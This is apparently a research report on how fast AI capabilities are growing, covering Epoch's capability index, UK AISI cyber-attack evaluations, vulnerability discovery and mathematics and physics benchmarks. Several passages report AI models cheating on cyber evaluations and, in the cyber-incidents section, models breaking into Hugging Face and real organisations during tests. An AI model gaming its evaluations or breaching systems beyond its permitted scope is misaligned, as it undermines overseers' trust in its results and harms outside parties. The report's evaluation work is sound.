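Epoch AI's latest trend estimates use data from September 1, 2026, and include only models that set a record when they came out. Scores rose by 14 points a year across the 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Fable 5 in June 2026, compared with six points a year across the ten earlier-style models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The trend line for reasoning models also started higher, at 137.3 in mid-September 2024. That was 4.7 points above the line for earlier-style models, or about nine months of progress at the old pace.

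An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, put all models in one series. It found that progress was nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at 15.5 points a year compared with 8.3. Both analyses show much faster progress since some time in 2024, and their figures for the recent pace are similar. Their figures for the pace before then differ more, partly because the earlier analysis went back to 2021.

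The September trend has predicted well so far. It predicted 165.3 for September 3, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and Astra scored 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 (Jaeho Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By October 23, Astra shared the lead with Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 was then at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the top score must have been higher. Published scores can move by a point or two, as Fable 5.1's did, because Epoch refits the whole index as results come in. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) has since put those two newer models at the top. For early December, the trend predicts about 169, with a 90% interval from 165 to 175.

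### Detecting a change of pace

To look for an acceleration, Epoch's earlier analysis fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date, t₀:

ECI at time t = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t₀)

Before the break, the last term is zero and the index rises by b points a year. After the break, it rises by b + c points a year, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. Epoch tried 5,000 break dates on 17 record-setting models, and April 8, 2024 gave the closest fit. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a slope ratio of about 1.85.

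Two lines can always fit at least as closely as one, so Epoch used two standard measures that penalize a model for extra parameters. Both favored two lines, one in about 90% of 2,000 resampled data sets and the other in about 80%. Across the resamples, the 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the break could fall anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. The results are good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that the rate of progress almost exactly doubled.

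The best break date is oddly early, five months before the first reasoning model. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another LessWrong post, notes a similar mismatch for time horizons and adds that several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend. The method may explain part of the mismatch. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump, so the fit has to start climbing early. If we extend the two lines from the September 2026 analysis backwards, they cross in February 2024, seven months before the jump.

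But Epoch's own scores also partly support the post. The record rose by only 1.4 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, in the 13 months to April 2024. Models without reasoning then raised it by another ten points over the next 11 months, so the average of six points a year combines a nearly flat year with a fast one. Some of the flatness may be measurement error, since GPT-4's interval runs from 121 to 130, but reasoning may not be the only cause of the speedup.

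The true trend may not have a sharp break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares four measures of progress, fitted eight possible trend shapes to early data and tested how well each predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best where there was an acceleration, but several curves that speed up gradually also did well. A two-line fit would give a single break date even if the trend followed one of these gradual curves.

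### Using the slope ratio as an alarm

A slope ratio is most useful if it detects an acceleration that is still under way. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which the pace suddenly doubled. When all models accelerated and the noise was moderate, their method detected the change within two to three months. But it also detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its detections would be real.

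The paper set its threshold for detecting an acceleration at a slope ratio of 2. The historical data gave a ratio of 1.95, with a break in April 2024, so the method would have missed the clearest acceleration on record. The paper recommends the method only as a prompt for further investigation, which seems right.

The most recent break dates are the hardest to judge because so few models come after them. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 3.2 points more than the previous record holder, which came out seven weeks earlier. That is a rate of almost 24 points a year. Fable 5 then added 0.8 points in about the same time, or six a year. Both gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, yet progress could have appeared to speed up or slow down depending on which interval the break was placed before.

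Anthropic had this problem with the AECI, its internal version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the company's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, lists slope ratios of 1.86, 2.00 and 4.28, depending on which of three earlier models marks the break in the trend. The latest break date gives the largest ratio. Reports of a slope ratio for recent months should also include the ratios for at least a few other break dates.

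More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, because they put more points in the later part of the chart. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, but since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch's 2026 comparison still found the acceleration after checking for the effect of release frequency. It drew a line between successive records and took a value for every day, so that months with few releases counted as much as months with many.

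That correction can't account for a change in how long companies hold models back. Suppose a company used to wait six months to release a finished model and now waits two. At 14 points a year, the public record would rise by an extra 4.7 points during the changeover, even if progress inside the company had not sped up. Longer delays would make progress look slower. Some models are never released, so a trend built from public releases leaves them out. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

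Adding unreleased models to a series of public ones creates a different problem. A model five points above the public record is about four months ahead at the current pace. If researchers date it by when the company finished it, but date the older models by their public release, the line bends upwards at the end. Using the same kind of date throughout is safest, but outsiders can seldom do this for the AECI because, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic publishes the scores only as a plot.

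### One number for many skills

The formula simplifies by giving each model a single capability, but it works fairly well on average. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions account for 81% of the variation. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. An earlier Epoch analysis found that, after general capability, the most important dimension in the scores was a mixture of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics, which Epoch called "Claudiness".

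The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues think their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Because they use each benchmark's average score rather than the answers to individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent attempt to separate several kinds of ability, produced different values from Epoch's partly because it used more benchmarks and left out eight that are easy for people.

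Scaffolds can have an even larger effect. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, would correspond to capabilities about 32 points apart, or more than two years of progress at the current pace. Combining many benchmarks reduces this error but doesn't remove it if better scaffolds raise scores on many of them at about the same time.

Lewis doubts that any scale of AI capability has equal steps, and compares the ECI to IQ. The gap between IQs of 85 and 100 equals the gap between 115 and 130 only because of how psychologists built the scale. Epoch says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI, though other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Lewis also warns against treating the index and the time horizon as independent evidence for the 2024 acceleration. People design benchmarks with current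 models in mind, so both measures could share the same distortion. This objection is fair, but it doesn't explain away the acceleration. The safest description is that models began to improve faster at the kinds of task benchmarks contain.

### Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how Epoch builds the versions of the ECI it publishes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculates the models' capabilities from their mathematics scores alone. A model needs at least two scores in a domain to get an ECI for it. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 has the mathematics scores Epoch would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

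The general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so for cybersecurity Epoch first refits the whole index with 34 more and then follows the same procedure.

These indices can't show which domain improves faster in the long run, because the method makes them all rise at the pace of the general index. Suppose general capability rises by ten points in a year while scores on a mathematics benchmark go from 27% to 73%. In log-odds, the scores move from −1 to 1, a change of 2, so the general fit gives the benchmark a slope of 2/10, or 0.2. If mathematics had improved twice as fast, from 12% to 88%, the change in log-odds would be 4. But the general fit has only one capability number for each model, and if mathematics is a small part of the index, that number would still rise by about ten. The faster improvement would therefore only make the benchmark's slope steeper, at 0.4. When Epoch converts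 the scores back into a mathematics index, it divides the change in log-odds by the slope, which gives ten points in both cases (2/0.2 and 4/0.4).

The reference models add to the effect because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 on every version of the index. Every domain therefore shows a 20-point gain between the two models, regardless of the actual improvement. If cyber skills had improved three times as fast as software engineering since 2024, the two indices could still rise at the same rate.

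The indices are better at showing a model's strengths at one moment. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record and four points above its general score, but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. The indices can also show a one-off jump, or a company's models going from weak to strong in a domain. The rescaling also preserves time lags, because stretching a scale doesn't change when a model reached a given score. Mantell and Stewart could therefore report that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

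## Progress in cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides the best evidence on how fast AI's hacking ability is growing, since Epoch's domain indices can't show a long-run rate. AISI measures this growth by applying METR's time-horizon method to cyber tasks. It also tests whether models can complete a whole attack on a simulated company network. In April 2026, two models came close to the limit of what AISI could measure on both kinds of test.

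### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI's main suite has 96 self-contained "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small system to reach a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest 18 of the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time need a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest eight need ten years or more in the field.

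*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how AISI calculates a time horizon from results on these tasks. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, with each attempt capped at 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. METR's headline horizons use a 50% success rate, so the hours on the two charts aren't comparable.

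In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or growth of almost six times a year.

The two doubling times may differ because they cover different periods, rather than because the pace jumped over that winter. The eight-month figure, which the UK AI Security Institute published as an upper bound, was based on models released between early 2023 and mid-2025 and on expert estimates of how long the tasks take. The 4.7-month figure covers only the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Leaving out the slower early years shortens the doubling time even if the pace has not changed recently. Growth still seems to have been faster since late 2024, because the choice of period would matter little if growth had been steady.

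Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar pattern in a study with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, so the recent rate is about 1.7 times the rate for the whole period. These figures are better evidence of acceleration than AISI's two estimates because both come from one study.

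AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But the estimate predates Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, which performed well above the eight-month and 4.7-month trends. In May, AISI thought it was too early to tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. By late November, it had not published a newer doubling time.

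### What the token cap does

AISI caps tokens partly to keep old and new models comparable, and partly so that the newest models still fail sometimes. The suite has six tasks of eight hours or more. With the cap in place, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours. If a model hardly ever fails at that length, a curve that drops to 80% success at 20 hours fits the results about as well as one that drops to 80% at 200. Even with the cap, the top of the scale depends on those six long tasks, and AISI has only a few human timings for them. If the six suit AI models unusually well, the newest horizon estimates are too long.

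The cap also limits models' performance. Working with the security testing company Irregular, AISI gave models far larger token budgets and found that success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra tokens because they tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so an attacker could easily afford 20 times the cap.

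The token cap affects the measured rate of improvement as well as the measured level of capability, because newer models make better use of large token budgets. For models released in the year to July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same ratio held for the whole period since late 2024, a doubling time of 4.7 months would become about 2.9 months.

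For this analysis, AISI used a statistical fit that penalises extreme values, which let it estimate horizons at the larger budget after all. Frontier models' horizon rose from roughly two hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour figure is imprecise because it is longer than the longest task AISI described in May. AISI fits its curve to the whole suite, so failures on shorter tasks can bring the horizon down to two hours even for models that solve every eight-hour task.

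The low token cap shows how much more models can do with the same number of tokens, while the high cap is closer to what someone willing to pay could achieve. The high cap matters more for judging danger, so the 4.7-month estimate probably understates how fast models improved over the period it covers.

The success rates could instead be too high, because graders may have missed some cheating. In July 2026, AISI found that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The overstatement could be growing over time if newer models cheat more skilfully.

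### Attacks on simulated networks

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion involves many steps across many machines, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. AISI therefore built simulated networks, called cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is a company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. In both, the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network.

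*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these two ranges. The models got further with larger token budgets, with no sign of levelling off, but none finished either range. Mythos Preview was later the first model to finish The Last Ones.

| Model | Results reported | Completed attempts at The Last Ones |
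|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | July 2026 | 8 of 10 |
| Kimi K3, open-weight | July–August 2026 | 1 of 10 |

The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Opus 5 result comes from AISI's tests for Anthropic's safety document, as quoted in onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*.

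Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar scores. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between 7% and 65%, and six in ten with a rate between 26% and 88%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports two completions by GPT-5.5 in AISI's first tests, but the difference between that and the three in the table is too small to be meaningful. The change from no completions to several is much harder to attribute to chance, because several models have now managed it.

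The average number of steps completed makes better use of the data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps. By the summer, the strongest US models averaged 28.5, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that CAISI and AISI tested jointly, averaged 17. It trails Mythos Preview on this measure, despite completing one run. Still, anyone can download Kimi K3, and it sometimes takes over a small, weakly defended network.

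Such attacks are also cheap. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, and on AISI's cyber tests they matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open models from most of 2025 lagged by six to ten months. However, the closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched came out before Mythos Preview, so the shorter lag doesn't show how quickly open models will reach its level.

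AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company because nobody monitors the network, the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, and AISI built in a route to the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's average success rate on multi-stage attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On separate tasks that test evasion, the two models scored 52% and 51%. The lack of defences on AISI's ranges may therefore matter, since evasion, the skill those ranges required least, hardly improved between the two models. AISI is adding active defences to its tests, which should show whether it does.

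### Exploiting known weaknesses

Finding a flaw in software and turning it into a working attack are different skills. A model might find a flaw by reading through a program for lines that could corrupt the computer's memory. To exploit it, the model has to work out an input that corrupts the memory in exactly the way needed to take control. An attacker starting from scratch needs both skills, but a defender who wants to repair the flaw may need only the first.

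Models can be good at finding software flaws and much worse at exploiting them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, had improved at finding flaws but was still substantially behind Anthropic's more specialised model, Mythos 5, at exploiting them. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model 250 chances to turn Firefox crashes into full working exploits. According to onyxdigital, the earlier Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials, Opus 5 in 52.4% and Mythos 5 in 88.4%.

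Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks into one cyber index, which mostly measures exploitation, and fits a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval of three to 13 months), meaning that the old trend would have reached its score seven months later. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of one to five months).

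Epoch traced much of the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. An early internal version was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Their scores differed clearly on newer, harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

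The wide interval suggests that the size of the jump is less certain than its existence. The index also does not fully confirm AISI's findings, because the index's benchmarks include AISI's own tasks and network ranges. A strong result on the ranges raises a model's position in both the index and AISI's results.

Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills, according to Axios. GPT-5.5 matched the weaker version of Mythos Preview within weeks. By July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol far above the old trend too. Even if only Sol counts as a true match for the April version, Anthropic's shortest estimate was about double the actual time.

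GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench in September, so that benchmark can't measure how far ahead it is. On OpenAI's replacement test, which uses newer flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5%, according to the security company Penligent, which reproduces OpenAI's figures. Sol had scored 78.5% on the original ExploitBench. Some of that drop may be because models had seen the old answers, but the new flaws may also be harder, and the original benchmark gives partial credit for getting some of the way to full control. Comparing the two models on the new flaws is more reliable than comparing Sol's scores across the two tests, and it shows a large gain in a few months.

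Astra's gain makes it less likely that the jump in April was a one-off. Anthropic's models have improved less since June. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 on its cyber tests.

### Finding new weaknesses

In June 2026, Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it used public records instead. Software companies and security researchers register flaws in a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which also rates their severity. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of new high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In June it reached about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Mythos Preview, as Mantell and Stewart reported.

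The rise has continued and extends beyond those 21 organisations. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts records from everyone who reports to the list. In 2025, these contributors registered an average of about 1,630 high-severity and critical flaws a month. The monthly count was 4,125 in June 2026, 8,492 in October and 7,995 in November, roughly five times the 2025 average.

These counts are a poor measure of how good any model is at finding flaws, because they also depend on how much people search. If spending on the search rises tenfold, the count could rise tenfold with no improvement in the models. Spending did rise sharply. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI started a similar programme in May.

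The timing is also hard to interpret, because the list records when a flaw became public, not when someone found it. Mythos Preview's first users were already looking for flaws before its announcement on April 7. By May 22, Anthropic said they had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, many more than the 21 organisations had published. Part of the later rise may therefore be a backlog of flaws found earlier. Across all organisations, the monthly count had already reached 2,926 in March, then fell to 2,561 in April. Changes in how organisations report flaws also add noise, as when the Linux project began registering thousands of bug fixes in 2024.

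There is also evidence that earlier models were already good at this. Epoch AI cites the startup AISLE, which reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. This suggests that an organised search with cheaper models could have found some of the same flaws. It doesn't show that the models are equally capable, because recognising a flaw in a piece of code is easier than finding it in a huge program.

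The best-known disappointing result comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily checked pieces of software. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems better than the AI tools the project had used before. Epoch reads this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found.

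That may be right, but curl is an awkward test because years of checking by people and several AI scanners may have left very few flaws for even a much better searcher to find. The result is still evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview can find whole classes of flaw that nobody else can. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also saw no entirely new kinds of flaw, though it rated the model as highly as elite security researchers. The difference between models could still be large on ordinary software that nobody has checked so thoroughly.

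Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in this work was in sorting real flaws from false ones and judging how serious they were. Its skill at exploitation helps because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Someone has to check every report, so a tool that produces mostly false alarms can take more time than it saves.

Later results from Irregular partly avoid the spending problem. Its FrontierCyber benchmark has 226 challenges on real software and devices, with no planted flaws or prepared routes. Some can be solved with a known flaw, but others require finding a new one. On the same set of challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found and exploited several unknown flaws that Sol had missed. Its successful runs cost substantially less at equal token prices, so a bigger search budget doesn't easily explain its better results. The benchmark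 doesn't measure finding and exploiting flaws separately, but it is the strongest evidence here that models themselves got better at finding flaws during 2026.

Neither model solved any of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The other difficulty labels were Irregular's predictions, and they hardly tracked difficulty for Sol, which solved 14% of the "easy" challenges, 15% of the "medium" ones and 17% of the "hard" ones.

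### Evidence from outside benchmarks

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. They used at least three previously unknown flaws across the two companies' systems. Epoch AI argued that the models' ability to do this was unsurprising, since several benchmarks had already shown models finding flaws and combining them into attacks on realistic systems. The incident is some evidence that those scores carry over to systems that weren't built for testing.

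Not every break-in is evidence of advanced skill. Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had reached three real organisations during tests, and onyxdigital notes that they got in through flaws such as weak passwords and an exposed debugging page. Older models might have done the same, given the chance.

Tests that experts ran on GPT-6 Astra before its release are better evidence of advanced skill. OpenAI tested the model on a browser and an operating system that had been hardened against attack. Astra found previously unknown flaws in them and turned these into working attacks. In the browser, its attack escaped the sandbox, which normally confines web pages, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

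Because the flaws were previously unknown, Astra can't have remembered them from its training. The result is hard to reconcile with Irregular's, which included no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though the two organisations may define "hardened" differently. OpenAI's examples are a handful of successes by one model, so they show that by September 2026 a model could break into some well-protected software, but not how fast that ability had been growing.

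## Progress in mathematics, biology and chemistry

The hardest cyber tests of 2026 are too new to show how fast models have been improving. Mathematics has a longer record, and a program can check answers without a laboratory or a network to attack, either by comparing a number with the correct one or by going through a formal proof line by line. In biology and chemistry, instructions that look correct can still fail in the laboratory, so written tests cover only part of what matters for harm.

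### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, when older mathematics benchmarks could hardly separate the leading models. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), describes the benchmark's history. More than 60 mathematicians helped write 300 new problems in three tiers, from hard undergraduate work to questions that doctoral students meet early in their research. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. Terence Tao, one of several Fields Medalists who took part, thought AI might need several years to solve the hardest tier.

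Reasoning models improved faster than that, and in July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems, to FrontierMath. Most of the problem writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each spent several weeks on a small research project and then condensed the result into a question with one checkable answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the hardest FrontierMath questions take a specialist several days. The model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens on each problem, and it submits a short program that returns its answer. Epoch grades only that answer, so a model can get credit for spotting a numerical pattern it can't prove. When Tier 4 came out, AI models had together solved three of the problems, relying on assumptions that were true but not properly justified.

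The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when the benchmark launched. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in early 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
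| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Revised | 97.6% |

The jump in the middle of the table is partly due to the revision of FrontierMath. While testing its models, OpenAI found more mistakes in the benchmark than it had expected. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag possible errors, which mathematicians checked. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had wrong official answers, a flawless mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original set, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% might correspond to about 60% on a set without errors. The launch score of 5% would become 8%, a small change compared with the rise to 97.6% in 14 months.

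It is harder to say how much mathematical progress that rise represents. Going from 8% to 97.6% is a gain of about 6 in log-odds, while Epoch's general index, the ECI, rose by roughly 16 points over the same 14 months. These figures are consistent if Tier 4 has a slope of almost 0.4, about twice as steep as ARC-AGI's. A slope that steep could mean that the problems are unusually similar in difficulty or that mathematical ability grew faster than general ability. The end point is also shaky. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public and Epoch leaves them out of its scores, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41, and one more would have made the log-odds infinite.

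OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of it, which could give its models an unfair advantage, but the scores don't show one. For the original Tier 4, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. The difference isn't statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if access had raised the scores. Anthropic has no such access, and Fable 5 still scored 90.2%.

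In September, Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, had seen earlier models look for numerical shortcuts, but found Astra's method close to his own. Epoch declared the tier saturated after it had been a useful measure for little more than a year.

### Research calculations in physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems intended to be ones that theoretical physicists would actually meet, whereas FrontierMath problems are written to be difficult. Specialists supplied the problems, usually by changing the conditions in a calculation from one of their own recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old. A typical problem takes a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. The team calls them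 "turn-the-crank" problems because solving one means applying known techniques to a new case.

The agents got no hints. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access, at an average cost of about $2.30 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and two open-weight models 27 and 21. Astra and Opus each solved 46 without the web, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Each agent tried each problem once in each condition, so 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from 89% to nearly 100%, and Astra's three-problem lead over Opus could be due to chance.

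At first the team marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When the contributors rechecked them, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right each time. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty answer keys distort the scores of strong models most, because weak models would have missed those problems anyway. Scores could then level off over time because the test had reached its limit, even if models were still improving. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who re-graded leading physics benchmarks also found broken evaluations, and that the best models were close to saturating those benchmarks.

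Other physics tests from the same months gave lower scores or revealed problems in the models' reasoning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, report that five models solved between 49% and 68% of problems that involved rederiving a published result, and between 19% and 74% of problems that changed the theoretical conditions. These scores count whole problems with several parts, which is stricter than marking one final number, and they also depend on which models were tested. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. The strongest got more than 95% right, but its written reasoning did not always support its answer. A physicist who wants to build on that reasoning, rather than just use the answer, has to check it.

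None of these three physics tests has earlier results for comparison, so they show how well AI performs but not how fast it is improving. Chandra and colleagues also caution that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into something calculable. In their experience, agents are still poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the first one proves too hard. As of October 2026, they knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an agent working alone.

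### Problems that nobody had solved

Mathematics has had many such breakthroughs, so researchers can test models on open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 conjectures from a website of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Bloom, who runs the site, chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. To succeed, a model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

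A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Further attempts with more money and different settings brought Astra's total to five. One of the five was a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, and Astra answered it in the negative. The initial benchmark run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

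The successes were fairly repeatable. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but all 172 attempts at 56 others failed. METR saw much the same pattern on software tasks, where a model usually either can do a task or can't. The low score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and then use up its budget translating it into Lean.

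As a measure of the pace of progress, the benchmark has the opposite problem from Tier 4. Scores have plenty of room to rise, but four of the five models scored zero. Two successes in 68 are compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 10%. The benchmark's value will come from running the same test on later models.

Adamczewski and Bloom built it because announced solutions are poor evidence of how fast AI is improving. They draw on Tao, who pointed out that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't give the cost or the amount of human help. He also noted that it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies don't try different models on the same problems, so nobody knows when the ability to solve them first appeared.

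OpenAI's mass release of October 6, 2026 answered part of this objection. The company had tried an unreleased model on 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses the release. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. An average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, a rate that Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics.

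Knowing that there were 4,000 attempts is more useful than having only a list of successes. But OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). With a list of those problems, outsiders could test each new model on them and count how many it solved, but for now only OpenAI can measure the trend.

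### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

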